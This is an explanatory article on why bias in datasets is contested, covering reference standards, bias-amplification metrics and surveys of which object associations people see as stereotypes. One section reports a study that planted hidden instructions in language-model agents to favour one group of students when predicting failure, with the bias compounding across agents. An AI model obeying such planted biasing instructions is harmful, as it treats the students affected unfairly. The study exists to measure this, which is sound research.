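# Bias in datasets without an agreed ground truth: why people disagree about what is biased, and what this means for audits

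## When does a correlation in a dataset count as a bias?

Bias in a dataset is a skew in how it depicts or records groups of people. Computer systems that learn from datasets tend to reproduce what the data contain, whether they rank search results or advise judges on sentences. Careful people disagree about which datasets are biased. For example, a collection of household photographs may show more women than men next to ovens, which anyone can confirm by counting. It is harder to decide whether the photographs are biased, because that depends on what the count should have been and whether the difference harms anyone.

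A dataset is a collection of recorded examples, such as 10,000 photographs or a bank's loan applications for one year. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "oven" for a photograph or "repaid" for a loan. Labels for pictures and text often come from annotators, people who look at each item and write down what they see. A model is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, such as the program a phone uses to find pictures of dogs. A protected attribute is a characteristic used to compare groups when checking for bias, such as sex when a bank compares its approval rates for women and men. Ground truth is the set of answers that whoever checks the model treats as correct. If the annotators labelled a picture "nurse" and the model labels it "doctor", the checker counts an error because the annotators' labels are the ground truth. Two things are correlated,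 or associated, when they occur together more or less often than they would by chance.

### Three meanings of the word

Statisticians call a measurement biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height, and the ruler has no statistical bias. The heights people give on dating websites are different. Both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles does not make the errors average out to zero. Calling these figures biased requires a reference value, the real height, but no moral judgment about lying on a dating site.

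In machine learning, "bias" often means any correlation between a feature of the input and the label, whether or not it concerns people. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, by Serrano, Dodge and Smith, uses the word this way. Its example comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators marked whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Among the training pairs that contain the word "nobody", 2,368 are labelled "contradiction" and 13 are not. A model can therefore get more than 99 percent of these pairs right by detecting that one word and ignoring what the sentences mean. This is a defect in a test of understanding, even though it harms no one. But models need other correlations of the same form to work. For example, a program that recognises trees will rely partly on the colours green and brown.

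In most public argument, "bias" means an association that wrongs or harms people. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) divides these harms into two kinds. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

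A count alone does not establish either kind of harm. In *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that labels men's faces "high income" more readily than women's. Designers who want the output to mirror existing incomes might accept this, while those who worry about reinforcing the inequality would change it. Both teams have the same measurement, but to reach a verdict each needs a further premise about who would suffer, how, and why that matters more than fidelity to the data. Neither a statistical deviation from a reference value nor a correlation that a model can exploit supplies that premise. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore reserve the term "problematic bias" for cases that a person has judged to be wrong.

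Researchers do not always state the premise that makes a correlation a bias. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology, all from before May 2020, and sorted them by the reasons they gave and the techniques they proposed. About a third (32 percent) dealt with matters such as system performance and had no apparent ethical motive. Another 16 percent gave only vague reasons or none. Thirty papers named allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The survey also found that papers used "racial bias" to describe quite different problems. One was a model that places African American names closer to unpleasant words, which puts the people a text describes at risk. Another was a toxicity filter that scores tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which puts the people who wrote them at risk. The survey leaves out speech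 and images, and its categories depend on the surveyors' own reading, but the gap between thirty papers and four is too large to be explained by how they classified the papers.

### One hundred pictures of nurses

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures, each showing one nurse, and 85 of the nurses are women and 15 are men. To call the dataset skewed, an auditor has to compare it with something, which is called the reference standard.

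The simplest benchmark is equal shares of women and men. Another is the share of women in the actual workforce, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly. In 2025, the country had about 3.5 million registered nurses, of whom 87.3 percent were women. (The figure averages eleven months because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October.) A careers website whose editors hope to interest boys in nursing might use neither benchmark and decide that one in three of the nurses it features should be a man.

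| Reference standard | Women expected in 100 pictures | Difference from 85 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 35 too many | Heavily skewed towards women |
| Share of US registered nurses in 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics | 87.3 | 2.3 too few | No skew worth reporting |
| The careers website's target | 67 | 18 too many | Skewed for this purpose |

The small shortfall against the workforce figure could easily be due to chance. If someone drew 100 nurses at random from the American workforce, the number of women would typically vary by three or so in either direction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, lists random sampling among the possible origins of a disparity, along with historical prejudice in the data and the workings of the algorithm itself. Chance cannot explain the distance from equal shares, which is seven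 times the usual variation, but this calculation does not show that 50 was the right number to expect.

The equal-shares standard keeps gender from becoming a clue to occupation, but it misdescribes the occupation. The workforce share is accurate, but anyone who adopts it for nurses should be ready to adopt it for other occupations. The same official table puts women at 33 percent of chief executives, so a collection in which 67 of every 100 chief executives are men would also pass. The website's editors can defend the purpose of their target, but no one can look up the number.

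A more technical measure of association still depends on a choice of reference standard. Bäuerle and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. Its formula is ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))] divided by −ln p(x,y). It equals 1 when the labels always occur together, 0 at the level of chance and −1 when they never do. If the 100 nurses are part of a collection of 1,000 single portraits, half of them of women, the score for "nurse" and "woman" is about 0.22, a clear association. If 850 of the 1,000 portraits show women, the score is exactly 0. The score changes even though the nurses are the same, because the reference standard is chance, which also depends on the other 900 portraits.

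Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues (2017), in *On Measuring Bias in Online Information*, studied this problem in search engines and news feeds, at a time when critics were accusing Google of sexism or racism in its image results for words such as "nurse". They defined a source as unbiased if the share of each value of an attribute in the results differs from its share in the ground truth by no more than a small tolerance. For the nurse pictures, the largest difference is 0.35 against equal shares, 0.02 against the workforce and 0.18 against the website's target, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the collection passes only against the workforce. The formula is easy, but Pitoura and colleagues called defining the ground truth "the most formidable task in identifying bias".

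Pitoura and colleagues considered several possible baselines for judging whether a provider's results are biased. An auditor could use the data from which the provider draws its results, for instance by comparing the political slant of a Twitter search with that of all tweets containing the search terms. (Studies of bias amplification similarly test whether a model's output shows a stronger association than its training data did.) But a platform's design already shapes what its users post. Opinion polls or other population figures could also serve as a baseline, but they exist only for some topics. Crowds of raters could judge the results directly, but people tend to dismiss as biased whatever does not fit their own beliefs. Pitoura and colleagues suggested comparing two providers with each other as a more realistic approach. This can show which provider leans further in some direction, but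 not whether either leans too far.

### Two readings of one gap

Some people think the workforce share is obviously the right standard and others think it is absurd, and much of their disagreement is about what a recorded gap reflects. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalizes this dispute by separating the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as a college applicant's ability, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as a score on the SAT, an American admissions test. No one observes ability directly, so anyone who infers ability from scores must assume something about how the two are related.

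Friedler and colleagues call one such assumption "what you see is what you get". Under this assumption, the difference between any two applicants' records closely matches the true difference between them. Under the rival assumption, "we're all equal", groups are nearly alike in the qualities that matter, so a gap between their records reflects unfair measurement.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers two groups, one of which the police arrest much more often for the same crime. Suppose the police rearrest 30 percent of that group and 20 percent of the other within two years of release. Someone who believes that the data reflect people as they are will attribute the gap to reoffending and regard a model that predicts it as accurate. If they instead believe that the groups are alike, they will attribute the gap to policing and object that the same model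 carries it into sentencing. The arrest records can't show which view is right, because they omit offences that led to no arrest. Both views could also be partly wrong, since unfair measurement can widen a real difference.

This choice affects which decision rules count as fair. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the records are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly can be fair. If the groups are alike, a rule that gives them similar outcomes avoids discrimination. But if the groups differ, that second rule gives members of the better-performing group worse decisions than it gives less able members of the other.

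"We're all equal" also has a moral version. A person can grant that two groups perform differently today, attribute the difference to their neighbourhood schools, and still insist that an admissions office treat the groups as equal because no applicant chose those schools. The mathematics is the same for both versions, but measurements of ability could refute only the factual one. Similarly, two people can agree that 87.3 percent of registered nurses in the United States are women, while one attributes this to what women and men prefer and the other to what each was encouraged to try.

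### Constructed labels, better and worse

So far, labels such as "nurse" have seemed settled. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that no label is, because people construct every ground truth by deciding what to record, which instrument and categories to use, and whose word to accept, and other decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.

Several of their cases have nothing to do with social groups, which helps the argument. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and reached 74 percent accuracy. The team then merged the types into five broader classes, and a new model reached 92 percent on the same pixels. Which set of classes is right depends on what the map is for, and a planner choosing a landing site may need a distinction that the merger removed. In another case, a widely used dataset of mushrooms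 labels those of unknown edibility "poisonous" rather than "edible", with no record of which ones they were. This is prudent when the labels are used to decide what to eat, but it misleads researchers studying what poisonous mushrooms look like.

These are selected cases, so they don't show how far results would move in a typical dataset, but they do show that the choices exist even in data about rock. Högberg and colleagues also argue that more data would not remove the problem, because someone has to decide how to collect and label that data too.

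Some sets of labels are better than others. A dataset that marks a deadly mushroom as edible is wrong under every convention a forager could accept. Högberg and colleagues want builders to document their choices so that users can tell where a ground truth is reliable and where it is not. Psychologists have long used construct validity to assess tests of things that no one can measure directly, such as personality or intelligence. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is whether a test measures the concept it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check this: whether the test covers all the important aspects of the concept, whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and whether they are distinct from those of tests of different concepts. The last two checks go back to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, according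 to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on the context of use.

Some constructed labels are bad measures, as "monthly income" was in the British benefits system Universal Credit. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the system measured it over a rolling period that began when a person filed a claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and could lose benefits as a result. Evidence can also bear on Friedler's assumptions. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which SAT verbal questions functioned differently for African American test-takers, which is a reason to doubt that those scores mean the same thing for every group.

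Such evidence can settle only some disagreements about bias. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. People who share an understanding but differ over how to measure it can test their measurements, whereas people with different understandings are arguing about values. Jacobs and Wallach want that argument held openly, because the people a system affects can seldom follow it once it is expressed as mathematics. With the nurse pictures, a checker might discover that annotators had mistaken some doctors for nurses, or that the workforce figure was out of date. If the count is still 85 after these errors are corrected, the editor who wants to recruit boys and the statistician who wants an accurate picture of the profession will still disagree about whether the collection is biased, though neither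 has made an error.

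## How is bias amplification measured, and what does the measure assume?

Studies of bias amplification use the model's own training data as the reference standard. If two thirds of the cooks in the training pictures are women, and the model labels five sixths of the cooks in new pictures as women, it has amplified the association. This standard seems to spare an auditor from having to decide how many cooks ought to be women, and the fault appears to lie with the model alone.

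### Women, men and cooking

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure using two collections of web photographs. In imSitu, each picture has a label for an activity and another for who performs it, such as "cooking" and "woman". MS-COCO, or COCO, lists the objects in each picture but has no gender labels, so the researchers took gender from captions that annotators had written, and dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. After they removed activities and objects that had little to do with people, 212 activities and 66 objects remained.

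For each activity or object o and each gender g, they computed a bias score:

b(o,g) = c(o,g) / Σ_g′ c(o,g′)

Here c(o,g) is the number of pictures in which o and g occur together, and the sum runs over all the groups. With two genders, the score for cooking and "woman" is the number of women cooking divided by the number of women and men cooking. A score above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups, counts as an association, so the cut-off for two groups is one half.

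The researchers computed the score from the training labels, written b\*, and then from the labels that the trained model gave to new pictures, written b̃. In imSitu women are 66 percent of the cooks in the training pictures and 84 percent of the cooks in the model's predictions, so the amplification for this pair is .84 − .66 = .18. The mean amplification adds up these differences for every pair that passed the cut-off and divides by the number of activities or objects, |O|:

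mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_{o: b\*(o,g) > 1/|G|} [b̃(o,g) − b\*(o,g)]

For imSitu, mean amplification was .050, or five percentage points. For COCO, the paper's text gives .036, while its results table gives .032 and .040 for two separate sets of new pictures. Activities with a larger gender imbalance in the training data tended to show more amplification. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88 percent in the training data to 100 percent in the predictions. Only 46 percent of the imSitu activities showed any amplification, so the average comes from large shifts in fewer than half of them.

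A simple calculation shows why a model might do this. Suppose that in half of all cooking pictures the person is too small, or turned too far away, for the model to tell women from men. If 66 percent of cooks are women, training only for accuracy favors guessing "woman" for all of these pictures, because that guess is right most often. Among 100 new pictures with 34 men, the model will then label about 17 of the men as women, so 83 percent of the cooks will be labeled as women when only 66 percent are.

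The score is convenient because it needs no correct labels for the new pictures, only the model's predictions. But it assumes that the new pictures have the same mix of people and activities as the training pictures.

### The oven and the keyboard

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, went back to the COCO predictions that Zhao's team had released and found that the score could point the wrong way. In COCO, 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens are men. Since 56 percent is more than half, the score treats ovens as a male object. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are under-represented next to ovens. If gender and ovens were unrelated, 1.29 percent of the pictures would show a man and an oven, and only 1.03 percent do. The model exaggerated this pattern and put still fewer men with ovens. The old score recorded the change as −.10,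 a reduction in bias, when the association between women and ovens had in fact grown. (Whether anyone regards an oven as a woman's thing is a separate matter.)

Keyboards show a different problem. Men are 70 percent of the people with keyboards in the training data and 83 percent in the predictions, which looks as if the model connects men with technology. The model might wrongly report keyboards in pictures of men, or it might wrongly report men in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two separately. In pictures of men, the model reported keyboards less often than it should have (0.20 percent of the time instead of 0.32). In pictures with keyboards, it reported a man 78 percent of the time instead of 70. The amplification came from the part of the model that recognises gender, so retraining the part that recognises objects would not have addressed the cause.

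The gender predictor also chose the label "man" too often overall, applying it to 75.6 percent of the pictures when men appeared in 71.2 percent. Such a predictor gives each picture a score and labels it "man" if the score passes a threshold. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the predicted share of men matched the real one, measured amplification on COCO fell from .040 to .001. The much more elaborate correction from Zhao's team reduced it only to .021.

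One threshold has such a large effect because 87 percent of the COCO objects count as male under the old score, so a model that predicts "man" slightly too often raises nearly every term in the average. The .040 reflects a real error, since the model did predict "man" too often. But most of it came from a uniform tendency to overpredict "man", and very little came from links between men and particular objects.

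Two models can also make the same number of errors in the same stereotyped direction and get very different scores. For example, a dataset might contain 50 women, 40 of them painting, and 50 men, 10 of them painting. If one model misses the ten men who are painting, the share of women among predicted painters rises from 40 in 50 to 40 in 40, an amplification of .20. If another model wrongly labels the ten women who are not painting as painters, the share rises to 50 in 60, an amplification of .033, which is one-sixth of the first model's score.

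### Attribute to task and task to attribute

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement produces two numbers. In their notation, A is the protected attribute, such as gender, and T is the task, meaning whatever the model is supposed to recognise, such as painting. Attribute-to-task amplification, written A→T, occurs when a person's gender affects whether the model reports painting. Task-to-attribute amplification, T→A, occurs when the presence of painting affects which gender the model reports. A hat over a letter marks a prediction:

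BiasAmp→ = (1/(|A||T|)) Σ_{a,t} [y_at Δ_at + (1 − y_at)(−Δ_at)]

- y_at is 1 if group a and task t occur together more often than chance would give, P(A_a, T_t) > P(A_a)P(T_t), and 0 otherwise.
- For A→T, Δ_at = P(T̂_t | A_a) − P(T_t | A_a).
- For T→A, Δ_at = P(Â_a | T_t) − P(A_a | T_t).

The term y_at fixes the oven problem by comparing how often each pair occurs together with the rate expected by chance, instead of with one half. The minus sign in the second half of the sum lets the score include pairs that occur together less often than chance, which the old score left out. Each Δ holds one side of the pair fixed at its true value, so an error in predicting gender can't be mistaken for an error in predicting keyboards.

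To test whether the two new scores work as intended, Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on COCO pictures in which they had covered the people, first with visual noise and then completely. A model that can't see the person has to infer gender from the surrounding objects, so T→A should rise, and it did, from .027 to .049. A→T fell from .001 to −.005, because the person's appearance could no longer influence which objects the model reported. The old score rose from .010 to .019, which might have led a reader to conclude that hiding people's gender makes object recognition more biased.

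The two directions also call for different remedies. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in captions removes T→A amplification, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications need to predict gender. That change would not correct A→T amplification, such as when the model describes a woman in a kitchen as cooking when she is reading a newspaper.

### A perfect copy scores zero

All these formulas treat the associations in the labelled data as correct. Algebra makes this plain in *BRIDGE the Gap*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a study of programs that mark short written answers in an eighth-grade science test in California. Human raters had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Students who were still learning English received the top mark less often than other students, and the researchers defined amplification as the growth of that gap when a program did the marking. They then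 showed that the definition can be rewritten as:

amplification = (FP_other − FP_learner) + (FN_learner − FN_other)

FP is the share of a group's answers that the program wrongly raised to the top mark, and FN is the share that deserved the top mark but did not get it. The right-hand side contains only errors, so a program that reproduced the raters' marks exactly would score zero, however wide the gap was. It would score zero even if the raters had marked down sound science because of awkward English.

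On five test questions, the programs widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3 to 9 percent of the existing gap. The researchers had cut the training data to one percent of what they had, roughly 1,400 answers per question, to imitate tests with few examples. So the result applies to programs trained on very few excellent answers from English learners, and more data might shrink the effect.

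Wang and Russakovsky accept that a perfect model scores zero, since this follows from what they set out to measure. Unlike a rule that demands equal rates for all groups, their measure does not conflict with accuracy when the true rates differ. They also describe cases in which it should not be used as a test of fairness, such as filling a gap in a sentence, where there is no correct answer and someone has to supply the baseline. They measured how strongly an occupation influenced the pronoun chosen by FitBERT, a program that fills gaps using Google's language model BERT. The program's output was the same in every row of this table.

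| Baseline for the pronouns | Task-to-attribute amplification |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | .137 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | .091 |
| How often each pronoun occurs with the occupation in English Wikipedia | .037 |
| US labour force statistics for 2016 | −.125 |

Wikipedia is the only baseline that was part of BERT's training data. BERT amplifies bias relative to Wikipedia but reduces it relative to the American workforce. The result therefore still depends on which reference standard is chosen, a disagreement that using the training data as the baseline seemed to avoid.

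Another case is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification between two racial groups at nearly every threshold for "high risk". But at every realistic threshold, there was a large difference between the groups' false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program had marked as high risk. The program's predictions matched its data, which came from arrest records that reflect policing as well as crime.

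### Engineers in generated pictures

Image generators raise the question of which training data to compare with. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, a program that makes pictures from written prompts. It learned from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. For 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. Another program classified each face as female or male. With G as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T as the percentage in the training pictures, their formula is:

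amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In their example, women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent of those in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender in 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30 percent of the pictures of male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender. Among engineers in the training pictures whose captions also left it out, 10 percent were women, the same share as in the generated pictures, so the model showed no amplification by that comparison.

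The researchers made the comparison progressively closer and averaged the results over all occupations and prompts.

| What the researchers compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prompts with any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the captions most similar in wording | 6.76 |
| Prompts with similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 |
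| Training captions, used word for word as prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the amplification disappears once the captions resemble the prompts. The rest depends on how the prompt is worded. It was 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of", and the researchers could not explain the difference.

These findings are good evidence about the cause but much weaker evidence about harm. When prompts resemble the captions Stable Diffusion learned from, it largely reproduces the gender shares it learned, so there is much less support for the idea that the model itself makes stereotypes worse. But someone who types "a photo of an engineer" still gets nine men for every woman. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that few users write prompts that look like training captions, and add that merely preserving a bias may also be undesirable. The explanation does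 suggest a remedy, which is to rewrite the captions to resemble the prompts people actually write.

A generator's settings can matter as much as the captions. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained such models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. They planted the bias themselves by giving each digit its own background colour in, for instance, 90 percent of the pictures, so they knew the baseline exactly. Without any retraining, one model produced the matching colour less often than its training data when it used few steps, and more often when it used many. Low values of another setting, which controls how closely the picture follows the request, also reduced the bias, while high values amplified it.

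Roos and colleagues also asked a later version of Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers. As they increased the number of steps, the share of pictures that fitted the male stereotype rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent. They do not call this amplification, because they had no reliable figure for lawyers in the training data. They also criticise studies that use the term after comparing a model only with real-world statistics, because that comparison can't distinguish a model that exaggerates the skew in its data from one that reproduces it.

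A related worry is that generated pictures will spread across the web, enter the next training set and make each generation of models more biased than the last. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated this by replacing 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the photographs in two datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion and training new models on each mixture. They checked for bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Some biases grew and others shrank, with no consistent trend. They suggest this could be because the generated pictures had much the same biases as the photographs they replaced. Another explanation they offer is that Stable Diffusion often produced blurred faces, from which a model could learn little about age or skin tone. If the second explanation is right, better image generators could change the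 result. The larger dataset was also less than a hundredth the size of the one used to train the original CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures and text.

### Balanced datasets and captions

Balancing a dataset to prevent amplification, so that half of the cooks are women and half are men, makes the 2017 and 2021 scores zero by construction. In Zhao's formula, for example, no pair exceeds one half, so nothing enters the sum. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, explain why a zero score doesn't prove that balancing worked. If most of the women in the balanced cooking pictures wear hairnets, most of the men don't, and nobody has labelled the hairnets, a model can learn to connect hairnets with women and label anyone wearing a hairnet as a woman.

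Their measure asks how easily one can guess one label from another. To measure bias from gender to task, they train a second program, which they call an attacker, to guess the true task label from a person's gender. They then train another to guess the model's predicted task from the same information. If Ψ_D is the attacker's success with the dataset's labels and Ψ_M is its success with the model's predictions, then:

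DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Before the comparison, the researchers add random errors to the true labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

They tested it on 6,156 COCO images, half of men and half of women, with objects also balanced between the two groups. As they covered more of each person, the model predicted gender by relying more on the background, including unlabeled objects such as ski poles. The new score rose from .023 to .104, while both older scores stayed at exactly zero.

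On unbalanced data, the metrics give contradictory rankings. Tokas and colleagues ranked nine image models trained on the same imSitu pictures. SqueezeNet, a small model, ranked highest for amplification by Zhao's score and lowest by the directional score. VGG16 ranked first by the directional score and next to last by Zhao's. Tokas and colleagues prefer their own metric because its ranking almost matched that of a separate measure of how much the concept of gender influenced each model's predictions. This gives their metric some support, but the separate measure is also a choice, and agreement between two metrics does not show that either is right.

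Tokas and colleagues describe a case in which their own measure, DPA, is the wrong tool. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires 50 men and 25 women, both groups have a hiring rate of 25 percent. These data are unbiased under the directional score but biased under DPA, because the four groups of hired and rejected men and women differ in size. DPA may therefore under-report the bias a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional score for hiring, and DPA for collections in which every combination ought to be equally common, such as women and men indoors and outdoors. So even the amount of bias in the training data, which was meant to be the fixed baseline, depends on whether unbiased means equal rates or equal numbers.

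*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) uses a different baseline. It compares a model's predictions with the true labels of the same test pictures and leaves out the training data. The paper's score increased steadily from 0.27 to 1.08 as the skew in the training data grew from 90 to 99 percent. An older metric for several attributes at once became highly unstable at the upper end of that range.

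Captions need a different approach because bias can appear in any word. An established method, LIC, deletes words such as "he" and "woman" and trains a program to predict the person's gender from the remaining text. If the program predicts gender better from a model's captions than from human ones, the model has amplified bias. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) found that LIC scores shifted considerably with the software that turned the sentences into numbers. Their alternative measures the two directions separately, and its scores varied much less. For gender, the variation was 84 percent lower on average when they trained that software from scratch.

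They applied it to 13 captioning models. All 13 showed less bias than human writers when describing objects given a person's gender, but eight showed more bias when assigning gender given the objects. A single overall figure would have hidden this split. Three of the 13 had not learned from the human captions in the comparison, so "amplification" does not strictly apply to them, but all eight increases came from the other ten. The split also matters for attempts to remove bias. Equalizer, a method designed to improve gendered words in captions, slightly lowered one model's task-to-attribute score (gender given objects), from 27 to 26 on a scale that runs to 100. But it moved the model's attribute-to-task score (objects given gender) from −44 to −9, so the model lost most of its advantage over human writers. Wang and Russakovsky had noticed the same side effect in individual captions four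 years earlier.

### Teams of language models

Since 2025 researchers have also used the word for systems in which several language models, called agents, pass messages to each other before one of them decides. These studies don't compare output with training data, which for most commercial models is secret. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a bias through the instructions. Their agents predicted which of 395 students would fail mathematics, and some received a hidden instruction to favour female students in borderline cases. The researchers compared the result with a run that lacked the instruction:

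FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_n − b_n)

FBS stands for "Favor Bias Strength". Here, b is a group's predicted failure rate in the clean run, r is its predicted failure rate in the biased run, f marks the favoured group, and n marks the other group. A positive FBS means the instruction worked.

The paper's summary reports that the bias of a whole system can exceed the sum of what its agents contribute. This was true for Google's Gemini 3 in the largest system tested. Three agents produced shifts of .077, .103 and .008 when only one at a time had the biasing instruction, a total of .188, but the shift was .366 when all three had it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also exceeded its total. The other three models fell short of theirs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached .090 against a total of .184. The results better support the weaker claim that biasing every agent has more effect than biasing any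 one of them, which held for all five models.

Two other studies each define amplification differently. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) compares the accuracy gap between groups in a whole system with the gap in each of its component models. Some systems were more biased than their components and some less, and the components' gaps did not predict which. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) defines amplification as the average change in neutral agents' opinions after a discussion with biased agents. A failure rate, an accuracy gap and a shift of opinion have no common scale, so a result from one of these studies can't confirm or refute a result from another.

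### The same model, trained again

Training a model involves chance, for example in the order of the training pictures. Two runs on the same data can end with nearly the same accuracy but quite different amounts of bias, because the training procedure optimizes for accuracy and does not control bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image model five times each to judge whether celebrities in photographs looked young or had big noses. The types ranked the same by accuracy from run to run, but their amplification scores overlapped too much to show which type was fairer. Changing the balance of the training pictures did affect the scores by more than the random variation between runs.

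The programs that marked science answers varied in the same way. On one question the average amplification over ten runs was .0097, with a standard deviation of .0081, so a single run could easily have shown almost none or nearly twice the average. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 reported a fairness result with no indication of its uncertainty.

Amplification figures are most reliable for models that sort or label things, when the researchers can inspect the training data, have repeated the training several times and trust the labels. Roos's coloured digits nearly meet these conditions, because the researchers set the correct share themselves. So does the science test, for anyone who accepts the raters' marks. With COCO, a mistake about the gender of the people in the pictures affects both the baseline and the score. Whether an audit finds any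 amplification can depend on the choice of captions and settings for image generators, and on the choice of metric for balanced datasets. An auditor who publishes a figure in those cases has to name the metric and the baseline, because a different pair could reverse the finding.

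## Do people agree on which associations are stereotypes and which do harm?

An amplification score is calculated the same way for a link between women and ovens as for a link between women and bowls. It doesn't measure whether either link is a stereotype, meaning a belief about a social group that is widespread in a society, or whether it hurts anyone. Researchers have usually made these judgments themselves, but Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*.

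### Handbags, ovens and keyboards

Wang and colleagues recruited 40 women and 40 men in the United States through an online platform. They asked participants whether each of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO was stereotypically associated with women, men or neither. Participants were to report American society's stereotypes, whether or not they shared them. Roughly twenty people judged each object.

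More than half of the raters saw a stereotype in each of 13 objects, including handbags and wine glasses (women) and ties and trucks (men). No one saw a stereotype in 18 objects, among them carrots, traffic lights and keyboards. In the remaining 49 objects, the majority, at least one rater saw a stereotype but most did not.

Raters also agreed more on some of the 13 than on others. For handbags, 21 of 23 raters saw a stereotype. For ovens, 12 did, the minimum needed to make the list. With so few raters, a second sample of Americans could easily have left ovens off.

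These answers differ from what researchers had assumed. Work on bias amplification had treated knives, forks and spoons as stereotypically female and keyboards and computer mice as stereotypically male. Wang and colleagues found that the public did not share all of these intuitions, most clearly about keyboards. The 2017 amplification score also classified ovens, wine glasses and potted plants as male, whereas participants associated all three with women. Only seven of the 13 objects it ranked as most biased were among the 13 that participants identified.

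A second survey asked 120 new participants about Open Images, a larger collection with 600 kinds of object. For 249 of these (42 percent), more than half of the raters saw a stereotype, compared with 16 percent for COCO. Part of the difference is probably because Open Images includes objects such as lipstick, brassieres and rifles. Only about ten people judged each object, so the line between stereotype and non-stereotype is even less certain than for COCO.

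Wang and colleagues trained several programs that might replace these surveys by predicting the majority's answer from how a language model represents an object's name. Given one stereotyped object and one other, the best program picked the stereotyped one 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It got handbags wrong, although the human raters had agreed about them almost unanimously.

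### Reasons for seeing a stereotype or a harm

When participants called an object a stereotype, Wang and colleagues asked them why, and whether the association was harmful. Of the explanations, 45 percent were descriptive, such as the remark that women often wear and buy handbags. Another 22 percent were about roles, such as women cooking while men go out to work. Only 3 percent were about how society expects a group to behave, for example that only women should carry handbags.

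The reasons for calling an association harmful were different.

| Why the association is harmful | Share of reasons | Example from a participant, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| It excludes people | 40% | People look down on a man who cooks dinner |
| It restricts people | 26% | Women are told they must prepare dinner |
| It implies a bad trait | 13% | Handbags suggest that women care too much about looks |
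| It demeans people | 10% | "Cow" is an insult for a woman |

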